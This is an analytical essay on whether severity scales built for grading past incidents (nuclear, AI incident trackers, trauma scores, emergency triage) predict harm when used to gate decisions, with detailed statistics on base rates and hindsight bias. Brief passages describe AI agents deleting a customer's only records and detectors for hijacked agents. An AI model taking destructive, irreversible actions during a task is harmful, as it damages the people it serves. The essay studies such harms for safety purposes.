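# Do severity scales built to classify past incidents predict harm when used to gate decisions?

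## Severity scales, decision gates and how prediction is measured

A severity scale is a set of ordered levels for grading harm. Nuclear regulators, hospitals, airlines and software companies all use such scales, and researchers have begun to grade AI incidents in the same way. Most of this grading happens after the harm has occurred. A decision gate is a rule that uses a score to let something proceed, stop it or send it for review before anyone knows the outcome. An organisation that already has a severity scale can easily base a gate on it, but the grades may not predict harm when used this way.

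In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company runs AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can send email, edit files and spend money. Its safety team spends January grading last year's incidents from 1 to 5. An agent that double-booked a meeting room gets a 1, and one that deleted a customer's only copy of its order records gets a 4. Two people grading separately mostly reach the same number, and the team learns that nearly all the 4s came from one product. Then somebody proposes using the scale to block any new action that "looks like a 4".

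The deletion received a severity rating of 4 because it destroyed records that had no backup. Beforehand, anyone could have seen only that an agent was about to delete a file. The company's agents may have deleted forty thousand other files that year without trouble, and none of those deletions is in the incident log.

### What the grades are for

A scale like the team's is a retrospective severity scale. People apply it once they know the outcome, and the level records how much harm the event did. Such scales are good for counting and reporting incidents and for deciding which to investigate. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, which dates from 1990, is an example with a narrow purpose. The agency's member states use it to tell the public how significant a nuclear event is. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe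 as the one below. The agency advises against using the scale to trigger emergency response or to compare the safety of plants, companies or countries. According to a guide from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, the agency also considers the scale unsuitable for choosing which events to study for lessons.

AI severity scales are newer, and their makers are more hopeful about learning from them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool in which a language model reads reports of AI incidents and grades the harm in each, so that patterns and trends might inform policy. The tool is now MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, whose scale has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in each of 13 categories of harm.

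Classifying past incidents doesn't require a forecast. For example, a count of last year's incidents rated 4 describes only last year. To use a scale as a gate, we need the probability that an action will end in harm, which is the share of harmful outcomes among all actions that look like it, judging only by what is visible now.

That probability is separate from severity, which is how bad the harm is if it happens. Multiplying the two gives expected harm. Suppose one agent is about to change the passwords on a live payment system, where a failure would cost $1 million and one attempt in 100,000 fails. Another agent is sending refund emails, where a mistake costs $2,000 and happens once in 50. The expected harm is $10 for the password job and $40 for each refund email, yet a gate based only on severity stops the password job and lets the refunds through. The company might still reasonably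 stop the password job if it could not survive losing $1 million, but that choice is hard to make sensibly without some idea of the odds.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a "serious incident" as one that leads to death, serious damage or another listed harm. A 1-to-5 grade is closer to the definition of an incident. It is also awkward to multiply, because its levels are ranks and a 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2. Mylius does not claim that a 4 for privacy equals a 4 for physical injury.

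Severity scales also differ in whether they count potential severity, which is how bad an event could credibly have been, whatever harm it did. This matters for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Some scales combine potential and actual harm. Under one set of definitions in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported incidents, "severe" covers people who were gravely injured or killed and people who almost were. Other scales grade only actual harm, so a threshold on the grade can miss a dangerous event that happened to do little harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten incidents through a set of criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. One criterion asked whether harm had reached Level 4 out of 5. An exposed database on a platform for AI agents scored only 2 to 3, though it could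 have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited it. That grade was accurate for the harm done, and the alert was raised by a separate criterion for near misses.

### Agreement, match and prediction

Calling a severity scale valid can mean that raters agree on the grades, that the grades match the harm that occurred, or that grades given beforehand predict later harm. Only the third is directly relevant to using the scale to gate decisions, and the first two don't imply it.

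Agreement between raters is the easiest property of a severity scale to measure, but even experts don't always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the potential harm from mental-health AI. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.40 counts as poor, was 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood of harm. The experts differed consistently, according to the clinical framework each one used, so asking them to take more care would probably not have helped much.

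Graders can agree closely when the criteria are concrete. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) grades the actions of AI agents on a seven-level scale, L0 to L6. The level depends on whether the action was reversible, whether it reached another party and whether it gave anyone new access. L6 is for a chain of increasingly harmful actions. Three language models graded 188 recorded episodes and reached 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But all three wrongly graded every true L6 chain as L4. Owiredu-Ashley offers the scale to support decisions about whether to ship, and the evidence for it is agreement among the models and with a program that graded the same episodes. Whether higher grades predict more harm later is untested.

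Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity* that, in tests of AI agents, raters who all see the same distorted input can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Agreement still matters, because a grade cannot predict much if two raters cannot give the same action the same grade. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for any score that gates deployment. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) calls reliable scores a necessary condition and treats whether they track downstream harm as a separate question.

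*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) distinguishes two ways of checking a test against an outside measure, called the criterion. The study assesses concurrent validity if the criterion is obtained at about the same time as the test score, and predictive validity if it is obtained some time later. Comparing last year's incident grades with last year's losses is a concurrent check, and a rather easy one to pass, because the rater knew about the losses while grading.

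A scale that sets severity by counting deaths matches the harm of a past incident exactly, but it can't be applied directly to a proposed action because there are no deaths yet to count. Anyone using it to rate the action has to estimate the count from other clues, so the rating is only as accurate as the estimate, even though the labels are the same. People rating past incidents can't easily judge how accurate such estimates would have been, because knowing an outcome makes it seem more foreseeable (hindsight bias) and makes the decision behind it look worse (outcome bias).

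A good predictor also need not resemble the harm. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but who uses a block test because the score may predict something that does matter. For the invented company, the best warning might be a missing backup or the hour at which the agent was running, neither of which is a degree of severity.

### Counting a gate's hits and misses

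To test whether a scale predicts harm, someone has to record the gate's decision before the outcome, then count how often each combination of the two occurs. The counts below come from a medical example in *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, restated as 1,000 proposed actions, 50 of which would do serious harm.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
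| Flagged | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| Let through | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful cases that the gate flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The other five are misses. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that the gate lets through, here 760 of 950, or 80%. The other 190 are false alarms. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, is much lower at 45 of 235, or 19%, so about four in five flags are false alarms.

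The cause is the base rate, or how often the harm occurs among all the cases assessed at the gate. Here it is 5%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would be 82% at a base rate of 50% and about 4% at a base rate of 1%. When harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than there are harmful cases.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, worked out how good a gate has to be for its flags to be right a given share of the time. The likelihood ratio, LR, is how much more often the gate flags a harmful case than a harmless one, or sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). With π for the base rate,

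PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

The gate in the table has an LR of 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. For half its flags to be right, it would need an LR of 19 at a 5% base rate, about 32 at 3%, and 99 at 1%. Pollanen puts the LR of current tools that score defendants in American courts for the risk of violent re-arrest before trial at roughly 2 to 6. Rescaling the scores does not change the LR at any cut-off, because the cases stay in the same order.

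A gate with a low positive predictive value can still be useful, because where to put the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Four false alarms for each true one may be acceptable if a flag means that a person glances at the action for ten seconds, but may not be if it blocks the action. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ovarian tumours, where a commonly recommended threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a malignant tumour requires.

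The invented company cannot work out its base rate from its incident log. It also needs the exposure, meaning the number of uses, actions or people at risk, and a log selected by outcome leaves out all the deletions that caused no harm.

Researchers can accidentally hide the same problem when they test AI detectors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of systems meant to detect agents that an attacker has hijacked or that are behaving abnormally. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases in the test sets. Real hijackings are presumably much rarer. Abbasi and colleagues then calculated how their own detector, which had an AUC of 0.879, would perform if attacks made up 2% of sessions. Its positive predictive value was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

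AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures ranking and does not depend on the base rate, so some researchers call it misleading for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues disagree because AUC has a clear meaning and was never meant to account for the consequences of errors, but they add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Their position seems right. Readers go wrong when they take an AUC of 0.879 to mean that 88% of alerts are real.

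Sensitivity and specificity can change with the mix of cases, although *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* describes them as generally stable for a given test. They may well be stable for a blood test given to similar patients. But when Abbasi and colleagues kept attacks at 2% and changed only how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks, the positive predictive value ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A gate tested on easy harmless cases will raise more false alarms when used on harder ones.

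Calibration is agreement between the predicted probability of harm and how often harm follows. If a gate gives each action in a group a 30% chance of harm, about 30% of them should end in harm. A score can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Dividing every probability by 100, for example, would leave the AUC unchanged but make the predictions far too low. Calibration can also worsen. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, reports that EuroSCORE, a 1999 model for predicting deaths after heart surgery, consistently overestimated mortality in data from 2001 to 2011, and that the error grew over time. A grade of 4 has no calibration until someone says what probability it stands for. To make its predictions testable, the team that wants to block anything that "looks like a 4" would have to commit to a figure, such as one in ten of those actions doing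 serious harm.

### How directly the known cases test the question

The ideal evidence would be a scale built to grade past events and then used unchanged to gate decisions, with a record of every action and its outcome. Real cases fall short of this in different ways. Harm scales for AI incidents were built to grade past events, but incident databases are a poor source of data on actions that ended well. Emergency departments and police forces have better outcome records, but their triage levels and domestic abuse forms were designed from the start to guide decisions in advance. Good results there show that ordered levels can predict outcomes when designed for that purpose, but are weaker evidence about levels borrowed from incident reports. Aviation has separate scores for past events and future risk.

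Software security provides the closest thing to a test of severity scores on their own. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw can be scored before any attacker has used it, so the outcome can't influence the score. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the national database of these flaws, warns in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", but many organisations use the score to decide which flaws to fix first.

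## How knowing the outcome changes a severity rating

Analysts can assign a CVSS score before any attack occurs, but nearly every incident grade comes from someone who knows how the event ended. That knowledge is appropriate for a grade that records actual harm. But reviewers usually also judge how likely the harm was, how much worse it could have been, whether staff should have prevented it and which signs they missed. Anyone building a gate would want to reuse those judgments, and psychologists have shown that knowing the outcome distorts several of them.

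### The first experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four ways it might have ended. He told one group nothing more, and told each of the other groups that a different one of the four endings had really happened. Everyone then estimated, from the account, how probable each ending had been. People gave a higher probability to the ending they had been told was true, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

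The review *Postdiction* describes a second early study, which compared people's predictions with their own later recollections of them. After President Nixon's visit to China, people overestimated how well they had predicted the restoration of relations between the two countries. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) reproduced both early results in a single experiment. Hindsight bias is well established, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 articles on it.

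Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked whether people also judge a decision by its result. In the first of their five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician chose the operation, which then succeeded or failed. The students rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded. The gap was 0.53 standard deviations (Cohen's d) when the physician had decided and 0.21 when the patient had, though with so few students the patient result was compatible with no effect. Each student saw both endings, and some repeated their earlier rating from memory.

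Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one outcome. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the decision averaged 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's. These effects are much larger than the original ones, but the two are hard to compare because the design changed. The replication also used only one scenario. Ratings varied more after a failure, so a bad outcome may reduce agreement between raters as well as lower their scores.

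Most of the participants would not have called this a mistake. When asked whether the outcome should count in evaluating the decision, they averaged about 4.3 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". In ordinary life this is reasonable, since a failed operation is some evidence that the surgeon was careless or the patient was sicker than anyone thought. But the scenario gave the risk of death as 8%, and one death is consistent with that risk. The outcome also affected the ratings of the 44 people who said it should not count. Those who read about a success gave the decision 1.71 on average, and those who read about a failure gave it 0.96.

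### Doctors reviewing cases

Professional reviewers do the same with cases from their own field. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. Each case had a good outcome, a bad outcome or no stated outcome, assigned at random, and was otherwise identical. The researchers chose the cases to range from excellent care to poor. The share of doctors who called the care adequate in three of the cases was as follows.

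| Case and quality of care | Bad ending | No ending | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Within each column, the doctors ranked the cases correctly, but real reviews mix good and bad outcomes. The abdominal case with a bad outcome scored 44%, almost the same as the trauma case with a good one, so the difference in outcome was enough to hide the difference between good and below-average care. The ratings from doctors who weren't told the outcome show where the distortion came from. In the abdominal case, the bad outcome accounted for nearly all of it. In the chest pain case, the good outcome tripled the share of doctors who accepted poor care, which is worrying for anyone who grades near misses.

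In the fourth case, a headache, doctors rated the care about the same whichever outcome they saw, and their average estimate of the chance of a bad outcome stayed between 6.6% and 8.0%. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad outcome was so rare that everyone recognised it as rare, and that outcome bias may be weaker where care is excellent. An earlier American study that used the same case also found no significant difference, so the result is probably not due to chance, but one case is not enough to establish why it occurred.

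The effect is easy to find in ambiguous cases. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) wrote six cases with two plausible diagnoses each and gave them to 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient with antibiotics for pneumonia and never checks for a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version and gets worse in the other because there was a clot. The trainee makes the same oversight in both versions, but across the six cases the supervisors gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25, which is below the Dutch pass mark of 6, after bad ones.

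In their written comments, the supervisors made more negative points after a bad outcome than after a good one, an average of 2.35 compared with 1.80. But about 97% of all their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, and hardly any mentioned the outcome. Someone reading the feedback later would find a sensible list of lapses in reasoning, with no sign that the list would have been shorter if the patient had recovered.

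Knowing the outcome affects some judgments less than others. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three fictional hospital incidents along with investigation findings. Although the paper is about investigators, only 41 participants were patient safety experts; 100 were members of the public and 71 were healthcare staff. The researchers varied whether the patient suffered little or no harm, severe harm or death. As the outcome worsened, the average rating of how responsible the staff were rose from 2.99 to 3.16 to 3.25 out of 5. The average rating of the incident's avoidability barely changed, from 4.02 to 3.98 and 3.98.

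Hindsight may still have affected judgments of avoidability, because every participant knew that something had gone wrong. The ratings were high throughout, and Lea and colleagues suspect that hindsight had raised them, but they could not check because the experiment had no version without an incident. The outcome had a larger effect on ratings of how important it was to investigate, which rose from 4.09 for little or no harm to 4.73 for a death. If organisations behave the same way, they will most closely study the events that ended worst, even when they could learn just as much from a harmless event with the same causes.

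### What a gate inherits from a review

These experiments measured judgments that appear alongside the severity grade in an incident report, not the grade itself. The distortion in those judgments can still affect a gating decision in at least three ways.

Knowing the outcome most obviously affects a gate through its training labels. Suppose the invented company from the previous section trains a gate on past agent actions that reviewers marked "should have been stopped" or "fine". If its reviewers resemble the Rotterdam supervisors, they marked some actions "should have been stopped" because of bad luck, and marked some equally careless actions "fine" because nothing came of them. The gate will then learn to imitate the reviewers' judgments, including the effect of luck on them.

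Knowing the outcome can also change which warning signs investigators find. Van Sassen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zwaan and colleagues in which physicians found twice as many errors in a diagnostic process when they knew that the diagnosis had been wrong. A team investigating the deleted order records would also know the outcome, and might list "no backup", "only copy" and "unusual file name" as warning signs. But perhaps nobody knew that the file was the only copy until someone tried to restore it, and thousands of the year's harmless deletions may also have involved files with unusual names. The same caution applies to any list of missed signals compiled after an accident, including OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

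A cut-off set in hindsight may miss cases. Doctors who knew that the abdominal case ended badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32% on average, while those who were not told the ending put it at 15%. If a hospital found that reviewers typically rated its bad cases at around 30%, it might decide to send every new case above 25% for a second opinion. But a doctor who met the same patient before the outcome would give a figure nearer 15%, so the patient would not get a second opinion. A list of warning signs drawn up in hindsight may have the opposite problem and produce false alarms, and an organisation could easily adopt both the list and the cut-off.

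The description of a case can also contain information learned later. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, took 1,053 emergency admissions and asked four language models to choose each patient's diagnosis from a list of 50. The models were right 25.4% of the time when given a reconstruction of what was on record as the patient arrived, and 45.3% of the time when given the history from the discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known. Deleting the names of diagnoses from both versions left the gap at about 20 percentage points. Much of the information was in ordinary clinical words, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding) in a patient who turned out to have a gastrointestinal haemorrhage.

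Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. The arrival record leaves out the bedside conversation, where a doctor might have heard about the black stools in time. Part of the 20-point gap is therefore legitimate, but the data cannot show how much. Even so, a company that tests its gate on incident write-ups may see far better accuracy than the gate will have on live actions, and removing sentences such as "this caused a data loss" from the write-ups will not fix the problem.

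### Language models as graders

Language models, such as the one MIT's tracker uses, now grade many AI incidents, and the reports they read nearly always include the outcome. There appears to be no published experiment in which a language model grades the severity of the same incident with different outcomes.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes the nearest direct test of outcome knowledge. It used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In separate calls, a model estimated the chance of an outcome before or after learning what happened, sometimes with an instruction to set the outcome aside and predict from the situation alone. With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash all departed from the human pattern, giving slightly lower estimates than they gave without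 knowing the outcome. Jhang could not explain this small overcorrection. Dropping the instruction raised the estimates by 3.9 percentage points in Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.9 in Gemini's higher setting.

That is mildly encouraging for model graders, but everyday situations from a public dataset are very different from incident reports, and estimating a probability is a different task from grading. Jhang also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who did find shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines.

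Older models gave more reason to worry. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight human experiments on moral and legal judgment with GPT-4 and three other models of that year. The models tended to exaggerate the effects seen in people, partly because their answers varied less. If current models exaggerated the effect of knowing the outcome in the same way, their close agreement on a grade might reflect only a shared bias.

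There is stronger evidence that other kinds of irrelevant context affect model graders. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a randomly chosen previous score below 4. Scores fell in seven of the eight models. The largest drop was 0.71 points, in Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and it cut that model's acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 222 business messages that another classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6% of them when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could. This effect is anchoring, a pull towards a number or label already in view. It isn't direct evidence about the effect of knowing an outcome, but it is relevant to incident logs,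 where a second grader can often see the first grade.

False context can still mislead a model that has access to the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but failed the run anyway after reading a false pre-screening note. Useful context can mislead as well. In *Curse of Knowledge* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues found that a reference answer made DeepSeek-V3 4.7 percentage points more accurate on ordinary samples but 1.7 points less accurate on samples altered to exploit it. Similarly, knowing the outcome helps a grader record harm but may well make the grader worse at judging what was foreseeable, so asking for both grades in a single prompt looks unwise.

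### Remedies and how well they work

The obvious remedy is to hide the outcome from raters, and the best evidence for this blinding comes from the doctors in the Dutch study who were not told the outcome. Their ratings followed the quality of care that the researchers had set in advance, without the harshness that followed a bad outcome or the leniency that followed a good one. The researchers did not check whether ratings made without the outcome predict later harm any better, which is what matters when ratings are used to gate decisions. Lea and colleagues still list blinding among the strategies that researchers should test on investigations.

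Hiding the outcome from reviewers is also hard. If a committee reviews only cases that went wrong, its members can guess that each case ended badly. Plaum and colleagues favour reviewing cases regardless of outcome, which would make guessing harder and would include some of the uneventful cases that incident logs leave out.

When a language model rates an incident, its training data may already include the outcome. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues told models to reason as of a past date and found that they often used later knowledge anyway. The outcome of a famous incident could therefore influence a model's rating even if someone had removed it from the report. Incidents that happened after the model's training data ends are safer for testing.

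Telling people to ignore the outcome does much less. Fischhoff's readers could not ignore it, and neither could the people in the bypass replication who believed they should. Salmen and colleagues' study gives a little hope, because participants who first answered with hindsight lowered their estimates when later asked to judge in foresight. In language models, the results depend on the task. When Kapetanovic and colleagues warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, the estimated loss of accuracy in labelling business messages disappeared, but the drop in scores on a text summary did not shrink. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop worse.

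Experience and reflection also do little to reduce the effect of knowing the outcome. The Rotterdam supervisors marked each trainee again after writing feedback, and the marks didn't change. Years of practice made no difference among the Dutch doctors. Safety experts in the study by Lea and colleagues blamed staff less than other participants did, but 10 of the 41 recommended something punitive after a death, compared with 6 after little or no harm.

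Making raters consider alternatives has better support. Hal Arkes and colleagues reported in 1988 that neuropsychologists who first wrote down a reason why each possible diagnosis might be correct were less likely to show hindsight bias than those who wrote none. Aiyer and colleagues cite a related result by Sezer and colleagues, who reduced outcome bias by drawing raters' attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating. An incident form could include either method by adding one question before the grade.

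Of the remedies, rating potential severity, as aviation does, sounds most like a ready-made input for a gate. It takes luck out of the definition of the grade but may not take it out of the rater's judgment, since someone who knows that a customer lost every order record will find that result very easy to imagine. None of the experiments here tested this. Researchers could do so simply by giving raters the same event with different endings, asking each rater for the worst credible result, and comparing the answers.

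## Triage in emergency medicine

Emergency medicine uses severity scales both to guide decisions and to classify injuries afterward. Nurses assign the Emergency Severity Index when a patient arrives, before diagnosis. Coders compute the Injury Severity Score from the patient's diagnosed injuries, after the scans, surgery or autopsy. Hospitals also keep records on nearly everyone they see, including people who turned out to be fine, so researchers can count how often patients are undertriaged (treated as less urgent than they were) or overtriaged (treated as more urgent than they were).

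### A score that needs a diagnosis

The Injury Severity Score (ISS) builds on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades each single injury from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical, survival uncertain). Later versions add a 6 for injuries that nobody survives. A coder finds the worst grade in each region of the body, takes the three worst regions, squares their grades and adds them up:

ISS = A² + B² + C².

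Baker, O'Neill and colleagues (1974), in *The Injury Severity Score*, give the example of a patient with a torn aorta (5), several closed fractures of the long bones (4) and bleeding at the back of the abdomen (3). The score is the sum of the squared grades, 25 + 16 + 9, or 50, which was the highest score anyone in their data survived. The maximum is 75.

The Injury Severity Score (ISS) adds the squares of injury grades because squares fit the death rates among 2,128 people in Baltimore hospitalized or killed by road crashes. Adding the unsquared grades didn't work, because patients with a 4 and a 3 died at a different rate from patients with a 5 and a 2, although both pairs add up to 7. With squares, a single 5 and a 4 with a 3 both score 25, and the death rates in those groups were similar, at 22% and 24%. The ISS explained 49% of the variance in mortality, compared with 25% for the worst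 single grade.

Baker and colleagues also took care to keep the outcome out of the grades. The injury scale of the time had special codes for anyone who died within 24 hours, however bad the injuries were. The researchers dropped those codes and graded every such case as if they didn't know the patient had died, because otherwise the score would have predicted death partly by recording it. But the coders still had information that nobody had at the scene. Pathologists had performed autopsies on 74% of the people who died, and the researchers based the grades on the autopsy whenever they had one.

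An ambulance crew might well recognise the broken legs of the patient in the example, but it could not see the aorta or the internal bleeding. Scoring the fractures alone gives an ISS of 16 instead of 50. A 2001 clinical guideline, *Injury Severity Scoring*, concludes that the ISS "is not useful as a triage tool", because nobody has a full list of the injuries before investigation and surgery. Baker and colleagues designed the ISS to compare groups of patients, such as those of two hospitals, and it does that well.

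### Judging roadside rules by a hospital score

Ambulance crews use a checklist of things they can observe. *Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Sasser, Hunt and colleagues, 2011) sets out the American version. A crew should take an injured person to the highest level of trauma centre available if the person scores 13 or below on the Glasgow Coma Scale, has a systolic blood pressure under 90, takes fewer than 10 or more than 29 breaths a minute, or needs help breathing. Further criteria cover visible injuries, how the injury happened and special circumstances.

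The ISS includes none of those vital signs. But the expert panel behind the guidelines used an ISS above 15 as the threshold for severe injury, where studies reported the score, when it reviewed the evidence for each criterion. The panel thus used a retrospective scale to assess rules that crews apply beforehand. Other countries also use the ISS this way. According to *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation*, a Swedish study of when to call out a trauma team, the American College of Surgeons bases its recommended limits for undertriage and overtriage on the ISS. A Norwegian study from 2026, *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*, still defines severe injury as a score above 15.

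American ambulance services had used the field triage guidelines for decades before anyone validated them prospectively. In *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines*, Newgard and colleagues (2015) enrolled 53,487 injured patients whom 44 ambulance agencies took to 28 hospitals in 2011. For a sample of 17,633, they compared the crews' use of the criteria with each patient's later Injury Severity Score (ISS). The crews' use of the criteria identified 66.2% of patients with an ISS of 16 or more (sensitivity) and correctly excluded 87.8% of those with a lower score (specificity).

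Only 3.1% of the patients had a severe injury. Among 10,000 such patients, about 310 would have a severe injury, and the crews would flag 205 and miss 105. They would also flag about 1,180 people without a severe injury, so the positive predictive value is roughly 15%. The likelihood ratio is 5.4, near the top of the range that Pollanen gives for pretrial risk tools.

A retrospective study from 2011, *A multisite assessment of the American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma* field triage scheme, found a sensitivity of 85.8%, almost 20 points higher than in the later prospective study. But its specificity was only 68.7%, so the rules flagged 31% of the people without severe injuries, compared with 12% in the prospective study. The likelihood ratio was 2.7, half the later figure. The two studies mostly describe different trade-offs between misses and false alarms, so comparing only their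 sensitivities would make it look as if the rules had got worse.

The drop in sensitivity with age, from 87.4% for children to 51.8% for older adults in the prospective study, is harder to explain away. Baker and colleagues had already found that, among patients with scores of 10 to 19, those aged 70 or over died at more than eight times the rate of those under 50. They suggested including an estimate of age in the tools that doctors use soon after an injury.

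English data suggest that no checklist of this kind will perform very well. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 triage tools to the ambulance records of 2,607 adults, including 928 with serious injuries. None came close to the sensitivity of 95% with a specificity of 65% to 75% that the American College of Surgeons recommends. The most sensitive tool, which the research team had designed, identified 72% of the serious cases with a specificity of 76%. Most of the patients were elderly, and 71% of the injuries came from falls at ground level, which give ambulance crews much less evidence of serious injury than a wrecked car does.

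Fuller and colleagues doubt that the 95% target is sensible. They cite economic evaluations in which the best-value rules had high specificity, because trauma centre care is expensive and few patients need it. Their preferred tool has a sensitivity of 37% and a specificity of 95%. It was the best choice if a health service would accept between 6 and 16 false alarms for each seriously injured patient it found. Whether it is acceptable to miss nearly two-thirds of serious injuries depends on what happens to the missed patients, who in England still go to a hospital.

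In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) looked at where 281,268 injured adults in Ontario first received hospital care between 2009 and 2020. Of the 37,174 with severe injuries, 63.5% went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. This is much higher than the American figure of 34%, but it reflects distance, transport and the crew's judgment as well as the triage criteria.

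The Ontario results also show how easily an overtriage figure can mislead. Tillmann and colleagues report overtriage of 12.3%, meaning the share of people with minor injuries who went to a trauma centre. Those same patients made up 52.9% of all arrivals at the trauma centres.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Hospital emergency staff treat every kind of illness as well as injuries, and they must decide which patients can wait. More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, with 1 the most urgent.

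The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. If so, the patient is level 1. If not, but the situation is high-risk, the patient is level 2. Otherwise, the nurse estimates how many types of resource the patient will use. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3, unless the vital signs are worrying enough to move the patient up to level 2. Blood tests, X-rays, scans, intravenous fluids and injected drugs count as resources, but tablets, tetanus shots and crutches don't. Someone with a twisted ankle who needs an X-ray and crutches is therefore level 4.

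The index contains two different forecasts. The top levels are about danger, and the bottom ones are mostly about workload.

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of the index, covering 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 hospitals in northern California from 2016 to 2020. To decide which ratings were wrong, five emergency physicians and three nurses listed treatments and events that show how ill a patient was. The most serious list includes death in the emergency department and life-saving interventions within an hour of arrival, such as putting a patient on a ventilator. A second list includes the same interventions later in the visit, along with some less drastic treatments. In the table, "critical" means anything on either list.

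| Level given | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two resources and nothing critical |
| 2 | A life-saving intervention within an hour | Fewer than two resources |
| 3 | Any critical intervention | Fewer than two resources |
| 4 | Two or more resources, a hospital admission or any listed intervention | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, admission or listed intervention | (not possible) |

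A computer applied these definitions to every record. Clinicians who reviewed 200 visits without seeing the computer's results agreed with them 96% of the time.

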